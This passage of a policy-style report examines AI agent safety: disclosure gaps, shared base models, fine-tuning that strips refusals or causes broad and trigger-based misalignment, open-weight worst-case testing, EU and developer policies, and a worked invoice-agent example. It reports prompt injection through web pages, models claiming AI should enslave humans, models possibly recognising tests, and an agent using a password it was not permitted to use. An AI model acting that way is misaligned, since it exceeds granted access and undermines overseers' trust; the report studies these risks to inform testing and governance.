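The agents also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and prominent by at least one measure, such as having a developer worth $1 billion or more. The researchers then tried to fill in 45 fields of information for each agent.

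Nearly all of the agents rely on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The main exceptions are agents from Chinese companies that run their own models. So a price rise, an outage or a decline in safety in one model could affect many products at once. Relying on so few models also makes evaluation easier, because testers who examine a handful of them learn something about most of the market.

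They don't learn enough to judge the products, though. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), although Staufer and colleagues count only two elsewhere in the paper.

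The agent types that act most independently also had the most gaps. The levels in this table run from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only watches.

| Type of product | Agents | Usual autonomy | Empty safety entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1–L2 while the customer designs them, often L3–L5 once they run | 69 of 104 (66%) |

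The index relies on public documents, and its researchers didn't test any agent's behaviour. An empty entry means that they found nothing, but the company may still have run tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The entries describe the market at the end of 2025. The index is therefore good evidence of how little a buyer could find out, but much weaker evidence of how safe the agents were.

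### Who controls which layer

Staufer and colleagues examined ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze more closely. Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the search company Perplexity. Breeze lets customers of the business software company HubSpot build agents from templates.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | OpenAI's own | Mainly other companies' | OpenAI's, selected automatically |
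| Scaffold | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot, with instructions from the customer |
| Approval | Required for sensitive steps such as a checkout | Not required once a task has begun | Required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| Where it acts | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | The user's browser | Mostly the customer's own records |
| Public safety tests of the agent | A system card | None found | A security test, without its method or results |

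OpenAI can trace a failure in ChatGPT Agent through the model, the scaffold and the computer it runs on, and can change any of them. It has much less control over the websites the agent visits. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use their Breeze agents, and customers can't inspect the model. Because Breeze selects the model automatically, a customer who reads about a problem with one OpenAI model may not know whether its agent uses that model.

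Security researchers found in 2025 that attackers could give commands to Comet, a browser agent, through text on a malicious web page. Opera Neon, another browser agent, had similar weaknesses. Agents can share a flaw because their designs are similar, so a company that looks only for products with the same base model may miss some of the agents at risk.

### Safeguards that harmless training can weaken

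Fine-tuning a model to improve it at one job can also change the rest of its behaviour, which most companies expect to stay the same. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gave early evidence of this in tests on Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Training on a few deliberately harmful examples removed the models' safeguards. More surprisingly, training on harmless data also weakened them.

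The models with broken safeguards still did ordinary tasks well, and some did slightly better than before fine-tuning. A company that checked only whether its model's work had improved could conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

Both models are now very old, but *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in agents. Training models to do agents' tasks, such as navigating websites and writing code, made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. Hahm and colleagues reduced the problem by automatically adding a short piece of text to the start of the agent's responses, which steered it towards refusing harmful requests without making it worse at legitimate ones. This fix is part of the software around the model, so a developer who builds a new scaffold for the same variant would have to add it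 again.

### Broad misalignment from a narrow task

Weaker refusals matter mainly when somebody asks for something harmful. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger effect called emergent misalignment, in which a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer in the training data contained a security flaw and no explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice to a user who was just bored. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned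 version of GPT-4.1, a newer model.

The researchers chose the eight questions for their interesting results, so the rate on those questions overstates how common the behaviour was. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%, which is still a large change for a company that only meant to alter how its model writes code.

Other variants helped to identify the cause:

| Training data | Effect outside programming |
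|---|---|
| Insecure code, without explanation | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, with users asking for it, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Harmful requests, with answers that comply | More compliance with harmful requests, but no similar broad misalignment |

Since the same code had different effects depending on the request, Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from the code. This explains the experiment well, but it doesn't give a company a reliable way to recognise bad training data. In another experiment, fine-tuning on number sequences was enough to produce some misalignment. The sequences, which often included numbers such as 666, were written by a model that had been told to be evil, but the training data left out that instruction.

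The GPT-4o variant usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a standard test of refusals could miss its misalignment. Betley and colleagues also made variants that misbehaved only when a message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Misalignment was stronger when the model had to answer in a format similar to its training data. This is a problem for agents because companies usually fine-tune them on examples that resemble their daily work. An invoice agent could behave well when a tester chats with it but worse when it fills in a payment form.

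Insecure code is an artificial example, but a company's own records may contain similar flaws. If clerks often paid new suppliers without checking their bank details, the invoice company might fine-tune its agent on thousands of careless payments. Nobody has shown that this would cause broad misalignment, but the possibility is a good reason to test the agent on more than bookkeeping.

### How common the effect is, and whether it is avoidable

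Later experiments found that the effect is far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models with downloadable weights. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, changing the random seed, which determines chance details of the training. They then compared how the insecure-code and secure-code variants completed 240 neutral sentence openings.

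Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect with both seeds. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models showed it with one seed. Larger models were generally more susceptible, so a company that tests its training data on a small, cheap model may get a misleadingly good result.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. They saved copies of each variant during training and looked for the last copy that was not significantly worse aligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%.

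Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because in their tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, performance on the coding task kept improving after misalignment appeared. A developer can often stop training before misalignment appears if it accepts a slightly less skilled model, so the disagreement is partly over whether that counts as a solution.

Early stopping is easy and worth trying, but the variant still needs testing afterwards. The evidence comes from only seven runs on five models, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that a variant is unchanged. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found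 no strong variants that learned the task equally well and were better aligned.

Other studies suggest that a variant's susceptibility comes partly from its base model. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned a variant's answers would be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity already present in the original model. Fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of data drew on this pattern. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

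If this result holds for other models, variants of one base model are not independent risks. Two firms could train the same model on completely different data and bring out the same hidden tendency. Their training could also have different effects, so a single "misalignment" score may not be enough to compare the variants.

### Comparing a variant with its parent

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark to measure such differences. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Variants with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

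That difference could decide whether the invoice company can use a variant. Deception would be a serious problem in an agent that reports on its own payments, while a tendency to give dangerous medical advice might never come up. The company couldn't tell from an overall rate of 5% which of these problems a variant had.

The design of the benchmark is also a good model for testing a variant before deployment:

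1. Ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, so that old faults don't count as new ones.
2. Leave out questions from the subject of the training data. A model trained to write insecure code has not changed unexpectedly if it writes more of it.
3. Train a comparison variant on the same questions with good answers, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.
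4. Measure ability, coherence and refusals too, because a model that has become confused may give harmful answers without any change in its tendencies.

The comparison variants showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the test questions alone were not causing it. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model on each dataset only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a different random seed can change the outcome. They also stress that measured rates depend on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. So a company should keep all three fixed when it compares a variant with its parent, and be wary of comparing its result with figures from other studies.

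Researchers studying the unexpected effects of fine-tuning can reasonably leave the subject of the training data out of their tests. Before deployment, a company has to test that subject too, because a payment agent that has become careless about payments is dangerous even if someone expected it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use can test that variant. A developer that releases a model's weights has to estimate what the most dangerous variant anyone might make could do, which is harder. OpenAI attempted this before releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025.

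Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests. They also made variants that were as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

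The refusal rate was easy to reduce to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered variant outscored human experts. A buyer who read only the released model's score would not have known what its weights could do after further training.

Even so, the variants generally did no better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The biology variant beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. Further training did little to improve hacking. Neither the variants nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without help.

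After reviewing the results, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because at least one existing open model already came close to the altered model on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

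OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. This outside review added scrutiny that a purely internal test would have lacked, but OpenAI still made the final judgement.

Wallace and colleagues asked the right question for an open release, and their comparison with other open models was conservative in one respect. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model to be dangerous but not its competitors' models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The study's main weakness is that its worst-case estimate depends on the methods of 2025. The researchers used fairly simple scaffolds and small training sets. Most of the hacking failures they saw came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as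 using time poorly and giving up too soon, and a better scaffold might fix some of those.

The argument that a release adds little to existing risk also gets weaker each time it is reused. If ten developers in turn each release a model three points more capable than the last, each can truthfully claim to have made a small difference, but open models will have gained 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

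### Why nobody can recall released weights

If a better scaffold makes gpt-oss more dangerous than the study suggested, OpenAI can't withdraw the model. The files for the larger version total about 61 gigabytes, and it runs on a single high-end processor. A website that hosts the files can delete them, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Those people can pass the files on, change them or combine them with other models under a new name.

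Legal tools don't help much either, because OpenAI released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable permission to copy and modify them. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but users would have to choose to install it, and anyone who wanted the old behaviour would keep the old files.

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model such as GPT-4o, the developer still controls the variant and can act later if the safety assessment was wrong. If the developer releases the weights, the assessment has to remain correct for as long as people use them, including with tools that don't exist yet.

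### The EU's one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model may also become legally responsible for it. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties as a provider, such as documenting the training data, cover only the modification.

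If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train, the guidelines give a figure to use instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

These thresholds are very high for fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trained a model on nine trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a modification would have to use more than three trillion to exceed the threshold. A dataset of 6,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains three million. By training on a dataset of that size, a company could change the model's behaviour as drastically as Betley and colleagues did with about a millionth of the compute that would make it a provider.

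Even the attacker OpenAI imagined might stay below the limit. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, so the limit of one-third is 700,000 hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, an attacker who spent $1 million would use 500,000 hours.

Compute measures how much work went into a modification, not how much the modification changed the model, so it is poor evidence about a variant's safety. Fine-tuning on a few examples can remove refusals, and most of the variants that became broadly misaligned came from training runs that a small company could afford.

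The rule is easier to defend as a way of deciding who should have a provider's duties. If fine-tuning a model always made a firm a provider, thousands of small firms would have to document minor, mostly harmless changes. A company can also calculate in advance how much compute it will use, but it can't know how much the model's behaviour will change until it has trained and tested it.

The rule leaves a gap, because the original developer's tests cover the original model, and a modifier below the threshold has no duty under these provisions to test the variant. Other parts of the AI Act may apply to particular uses, but a buyer shouldn't assume that somebody has checked a variant just because its base model comes from a regulated provider. The compute rule could remain for documentation, with a separate requirement to compare a variant with its parent model before it is used for high-stakes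 work.

### When a flaw in one agent should reopen decisions about others

The fine-tuning experiments show why a company can't assume that a base model's clean test results apply to its variants. Bad results are more likely to apply. If a base model ignores spending limits, a company should assume that its variants do too until tests show otherwise, because training on old invoices is unlikely to have removed a fault that nobody was trying to fix.

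A flaw that first appears in a variant is harder to interpret. It may have come from the base model, in which case other variants probably have it, or from the variant's own training. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that it came from the base model. It expects 90% of variants to keep a flaw that comes from the base model, and thinks that a variant would have the flaw for some other reason 5% of the time. The chance that another variant has it is then

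0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%.

These figures are invented, but they show the value of testing the base model next. The estimate for every other variant rises to 90% if the base model has the flaw and falls to 5% if it doesn't. With 20 variants in use, one set of tests would show whether the developer should restrict all of them at once or investigate a single training run.

Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, according to research cited by Schreiber and Goldstein. A company that trains an agent on a flawed model's answers should therefore treat the two as related, even if they have different base models.

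Shared flaws matter even inside one company. Suppose the invoice agent makes a mistake in 1% of payments, and a second agent checks its work. If the checker misses only 1% of those mistakes, one payment in 10,000 will still be wrong after the check. But if the two agents share a base model and the checker has half of the invoice agent's blind spots, it will miss about half of the mistakes, and one payment in 200 will still be wrong, 50 times as many. A checker from another model family is probably better, although models from different developers can also share weaknesses.

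When the company reopens a decision, it could keep the agent running but restore human approval for large payments until it has run its own tests. Its response should depend on how closely the agents are related and how much harm the flaw could do. A rare spelling mistake in a related variant isn't worth investigating, but a tendency to use passwords the agent wasn't given justifies restrictions even before anyone has found the cause.

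### Tracing what an agent depends on

All of this requires the people affected to know which model an agent runs on. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, labels that accompany an agent's outputs. For example, an agent's payment request to a bank could include a code that identifies that particular agent. The bank could then refuse agents that don't meet its security standards, or report a problem to the company that runs the agent.

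An identifier could link to an agent card with three kinds of information:

- the underlying system, including its test results, earlier incidents, training methods and the components it depends on;
- this particular agent, including its scaffold, tools, permissions and goals;
- the people and companies involved, including the developers, the deployer and the user.

Few agents came close to this at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. Such a signature doesn't show which model version the agent uses or whether anyone has tested it, so it would be most useful together with a card.

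However, a detailed card that records an agent's goals and contacts can reveal a great deal about the person using the agent. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more information only where the risk is higher, and limiting who can see it. For example, a bank might need to know that an agent has passed a security test, but not what else its owner uses it for.

Ecosystem graphs extend the same idea from single agents to the whole market. A graph of this kind records datasets, models and products as points, and draws a link wherever one depends on another. A company can keep a small version in a spreadsheet:

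| Component | Depends on | Last tested |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, version 3 | – | March, by its developer |
| Invoice variant | Base model, version 3; 6,000 old payments | April |
| Invoice agent | Invoice variant; scaffold; bank login | April |
| Customer email agent | Base model, version 3; scaffold; mailbox | Never |

If the developer reports a flaw in version 3, the company can follow the links to see that it has to reconsider the variant and both agents. If the company finds that the 6,000 payments include hundreds that went to a fraudster, the email agent is probably unaffected. A flaw in the scaffold would affect both agents but neither model.

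Such a record is only as accurate as the information suppliers provide. The invoice company should require its software firm to name the exact base model and any further training, and to give notice before changing either. Otherwise, a product that switches models automatically, as Breeze does, could suddenly make the spreadsheet wrong.

Public graphs will have larger gaps, because people who run downloaded models can leave out identifiers and never report what they have built. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud computing companies could help detect large deployments, which need a lot of hardware, but small ones would escape notice. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so somebody could fine-tune it, connect it to a mailbox and run it at home without appearing in anyone's records.

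## Rules that turn the evidence into a release decision

To decide whether to use an agent, a company needs a rule that connects the evidence to a decision, as well as the evidence itself: which model the agent runs on, how that model did in tests and what has gone wrong with similar agents. The largest AI developers have published such rules for their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a proposal METR made in 2023, and an edition from before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 counted twelve developers with a policy.

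These policies deal with catastrophic harm, such as attacks with biological weapons, so the invoice company wouldn't use them to decide whether its agent should pay bills. But they help determine which models the company can buy and what safeguards come with those models.

### Three developers' policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than five months after a complete rewrite. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The main public text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

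| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests of ability and alignment; safeguards in place | Tests of ability in a few tracked areas; expert opinion; tests of safeguards | Tests of ability; tendencies, affordances and past incidents |
| What starts an assessment | A schedule of three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | A planned release of a leading model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in deployment | A new model's first release outside the company, or a materially more capable version |
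| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |

All three policies give most weight to ability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems goes furthest beyond it. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and hide what it is doing. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the chance of a later catastrophe. The threshold resembles an agentic profile, so whether a model reaches it can depend on the model's job. A model might reach it when writing the code for training its successor, but would not when answering questions about invoices.

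Google DeepMind also considers tendencies, affordances and incidents, but its use of evidence about tendencies is questionable. A model reaches its Stealth and Situational Awareness level if it can learn enough about its deployment, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind may still accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies needed to do so. But a model that can work out details of its situation is more likely to recognise a test, so alignment tests that find no harmful tendencies are weaker evidence for a model at this level.

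OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it thought the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because a problem that needs a response from society may also need one from the company. OpenAI has since set risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

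### What makes a developer act

The *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

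In August 2026, OpenAI acted before it had established that a model was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that tests and expert assessments had left the company unable to rule out critical abilities. This standard shifts the burden of proof. If testers thought there was a 20% chance that a model had crossed a threshold, a "cannot rule out" rule would require the safeguards, but a rule that required proof would not. The "cannot rule out" rule is better when the possible harm is severe, although it will hold back more harmless models as it becomes harder to prove what a model can't do.

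Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to reduce the chance that a model reaches a critical level unnoticed between assessments. It requires a full new assessment of a later version only if the model's ability has risen materially and the rise could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. This rule wouldn't require a new assessment for a version that was no more capable but more willing to ignore limits. Monitoring might catch the problem, but only after customers had the model.

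Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and the riskiest internal ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. Regular reports make it harder to overlook risk that builds up over many small releases, but a small release can reach customers months before the next report.

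Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a trigger. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, is twice as fast as both the expected pace and the best sustained pace without much help from AI. In July, Anthropic clarified that this second condition would not apply if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but the overall pace stayed constant, for example because of a chip shortage. This makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but it is a poor guide to what a model could do for someone who stole it and had plenty of chips.

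The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is replacing its rules because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI already requires closer monitoring of advanced models that can use external tools, and designed the monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

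### Who has the last word

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of that policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

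At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage, from research to internal use to outside release.

Google DeepMind doesn't name its decision-makers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes the framework's new capability levels and stronger security but calls its governance section thin. Without knowing who decides, outsiders can't judge whether delaying a release would cost the decision-makers a bonus.

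### Agency and generality in the law

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act comes close to putting an agentic profile into law. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as systemic risks, and Annex XIII lists what it must consider. Besides size, training data and number of users, the list includes how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its level of autonomy and the tools it can access.

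The annex has no pass marks or weights for these properties, so the Commission has wide discretion. Designating a model requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but doesn't prevent its release.

The EU's *Code of Practice* covers similar topics in its lists of capabilities, tendencies and affordances. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes a different approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

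| Property | Annex XIII | EU Code of Practice | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Number of tasks; ability to learn new ones | Ability to learn new tasks | Complexity of the task |
| Independence | Level of autonomy | Ability to operate autonomously; level of human oversight | Level of autonomy |
| Access | Tools available to the model | Ability to use tools; access to tools, computing power and physical systems | Access to sensitive data and outside systems; permission to read or to make changes; whether people can reverse those changes |
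| Tendencies | Not listed | Include acting against human intent, disregarding the law and colluding with other AI systems | Appear as risks, such as unauthorised actions |

Under the Singapore framework, organisations should assess and limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, use technical controls and help users take responsibility for their part. The invoice company could apply it directly, for example by requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, as the framework recommends.

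If the company connects its agent to a second bank account, the agent's assessment under the Singapore framework should change immediately. The base model's status under Annex XIII normally would not change, because the Commission designates models rather than each customer's setup. The EU rules are therefore better suited to deciding which developers need close supervision than what one agent should be allowed to do.

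### Certificates and safety cases

A company could also require the autonomy certificate that Feng and his co-authors propose, which would cap how independently an agent may operate in a given environment. The invoice company could refuse to connect its bank account to any agent certified for L5, the level at which the user only watches. When agents from different companies work together, each company could also use the certificates to check how independently the other's agent may act.

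However, a certificate of autonomy doesn't establish that an agent is competent or that its mistakes are cheap. A safety case covers more. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that it won't cause unacceptable losses while paying bills of up to 500 euros with a clerk's approval. That claim could rest on four others:

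1. The agent rarely attempts an out-of-scope payment, according to tests.
2. Clerks stop most of the bad payments it attempts, according to trials with planted errors.
3. The bank's payment limit works even when the agent tries to exceed it.
4. The company will find out if the model, its tools or its instructions change.

A reader who doubts the conclusion can identify which claim to dispute. For example, if the supplier can replace the model without notice, the fourth claim is false, and the test results supporting the first may no longer apply.

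Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical levels. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that they have contained each risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a long-term aim because new levels of ability add complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

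### Three ways to combine results

A fixed bar is a requirement that no other result can offset. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, for example, the company could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. Even a very useful model had to meet one of these conditions.

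This makes fixed bars good at ruling out intolerable outcomes, but when there are many bars, chance can decide the result. If a safe agent has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Fixed bars also miss dangers that nobody thought to set a bar for. Two results that are each just good enough can be dangerous together, as when a slightly careless agent is paired with a slightly inattentive clerk.

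A weighted score lets good results compensate for bad ones. Suppose an agent scores 99 out of 100 for accuracy, 95 for consistency, 95 for robustness and 40 for staying within its permissions. With equal weights, it averages 82 and would pass a threshold of 80, even though it is unfit to hold a bank login. Changing the weights might fix this example, but the next agent could have a different serious weakness. Weighted scores can also count the same evidence twice, such as when two tests measure nearly the same ability. They are more useful for choosing between agents that have already met the essential requirements.

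A structured argument can cover combinations that a list of thresholds would miss, and can explain why a result from one setting should apply in another. But a skilled writer can make a poor case sound convincing. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the case assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious hazards.

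Even an honest argument can be weaker than it looks. If it depends on five independent claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the reviewer should be only about 77% confident that all five are true.

The best approach for most agents is to set a few fixed thresholds for unacceptable outcomes and use a structured argument for everything else. Someone who wasn't involved in building the agent should try to refute the argument before anyone relies on it.

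### The invoice agent's 300 clean runs

Suppose the invoice company has grown and wants its agent to handle 2,000 tasks a day and pay bills of up to 500 euros. The agent took no out-of-scope action in 300 test runs. By the 3/n rule for clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 20 out-of-scope actions a day. If clerks approve every payment and catch nine out of ten bad ones, up to two a day would get through.

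These are upper limits, and the true numbers may be zero. They hold only if the tests resembled real work and the agent didn't behave better because it recognised them as tests.

The company made two rules before it saw the results. The first bars the agent outright from holding a login that reaches the payroll or can change suppliers' bank details. The second limits losses from out-of-scope payments that get past the clerks to 1,000 euros a day, calculated from the upper bound. Two payments of 500 euros just meet this limit, so the company releases the agent with the approval step. Without approval, the company could lose up to 10,000 euros a day and would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring that figure down to 1,000.

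The clerks need testing too. At 30 seconds per payment, checking 2,000 payments takes nearly 17 hours, which is more than two people can do in a normal day. The company could plant 100 bad payments and count how many the clerks stop. If they stop 90, the 95% interval for their success rate is about 83% to 94%. At 83%, more than three bad payments a day could get through, so the company should start with 1,000 tasks a day until it knows more.

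The next table changes one thing at a time and keeps everything else the same.

| Change | Upper bound from tests | Bad actions a day after approval | Possible loss a day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2 | 1,000 euros | Release with approval |
| Payment limit rises to 5,000 euros | 1% | 2 | 10,000 euros | Keep the old limit |
| A related agent misuses a login | About 10% of tasks with a stray login | Up to 10 | Unknown | Remove stray logins and test again |
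| A fine-tuned model replaces the old one and passes 60 runs | 5% | 10 | 5,000 euros | Keep the old model for now |

Wider permissions raise the possible loss even if the agent behaves exactly as before. A second check that caught nine in ten of the remaining bad payments would bring the possible loss back to 1,000 euros a day. This works only if the two checks fail independently, which is unlikely if both clerks read the same misleading summary. The company also considers letting the agent edit suppliers' bank details, but its fixed bar forbids that. The 300 clean runs also provide no evidence that this would be safe, because the agent couldn't edit those details in any of them.

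Another company's agent, built on the same base model, used a password that it had found but had no permission to use. This incident changes which of the invoice company's tests count, because only 30 of its 300 runs left such a password within the agent's reach. The agent misused none of them, which leaves an upper bound of about 10% on its misuse rate. If 100 of the 2,000 daily tasks expose a password, the agent could misuse up to ten a day, and the clerks wouldn't notice because they check only payments. The company can quickly remove the passwords without knowing whether the two agents share the flaw.

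The 300 earlier runs tested a different model, so the fine-tuned replacement needs its own safety tests. It makes fewer bookkeeping mistakes than the old model, but that doesn't make up for the missing tests, even though a weighted score might treat it that way. After 60 clean runs of its own, the replacement could still take out-of-scope actions in up to 5% of tasks. If it then completed 300 runs with one failure, the upper bound would be about 1.6%, and roughly three bad payments a day could get past the clerks. That is over the limit, so the company should find out what caused the failure before deciding whether to fix the agent or run more tests.

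### Developers as their own judges

In all three developers' policies, people inside the company decide whether to release a product the company wants to sell. Outsiders may not even know who does the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, which OpenAI denies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are only allegations, but they show why a company's own assurance may not be enough.

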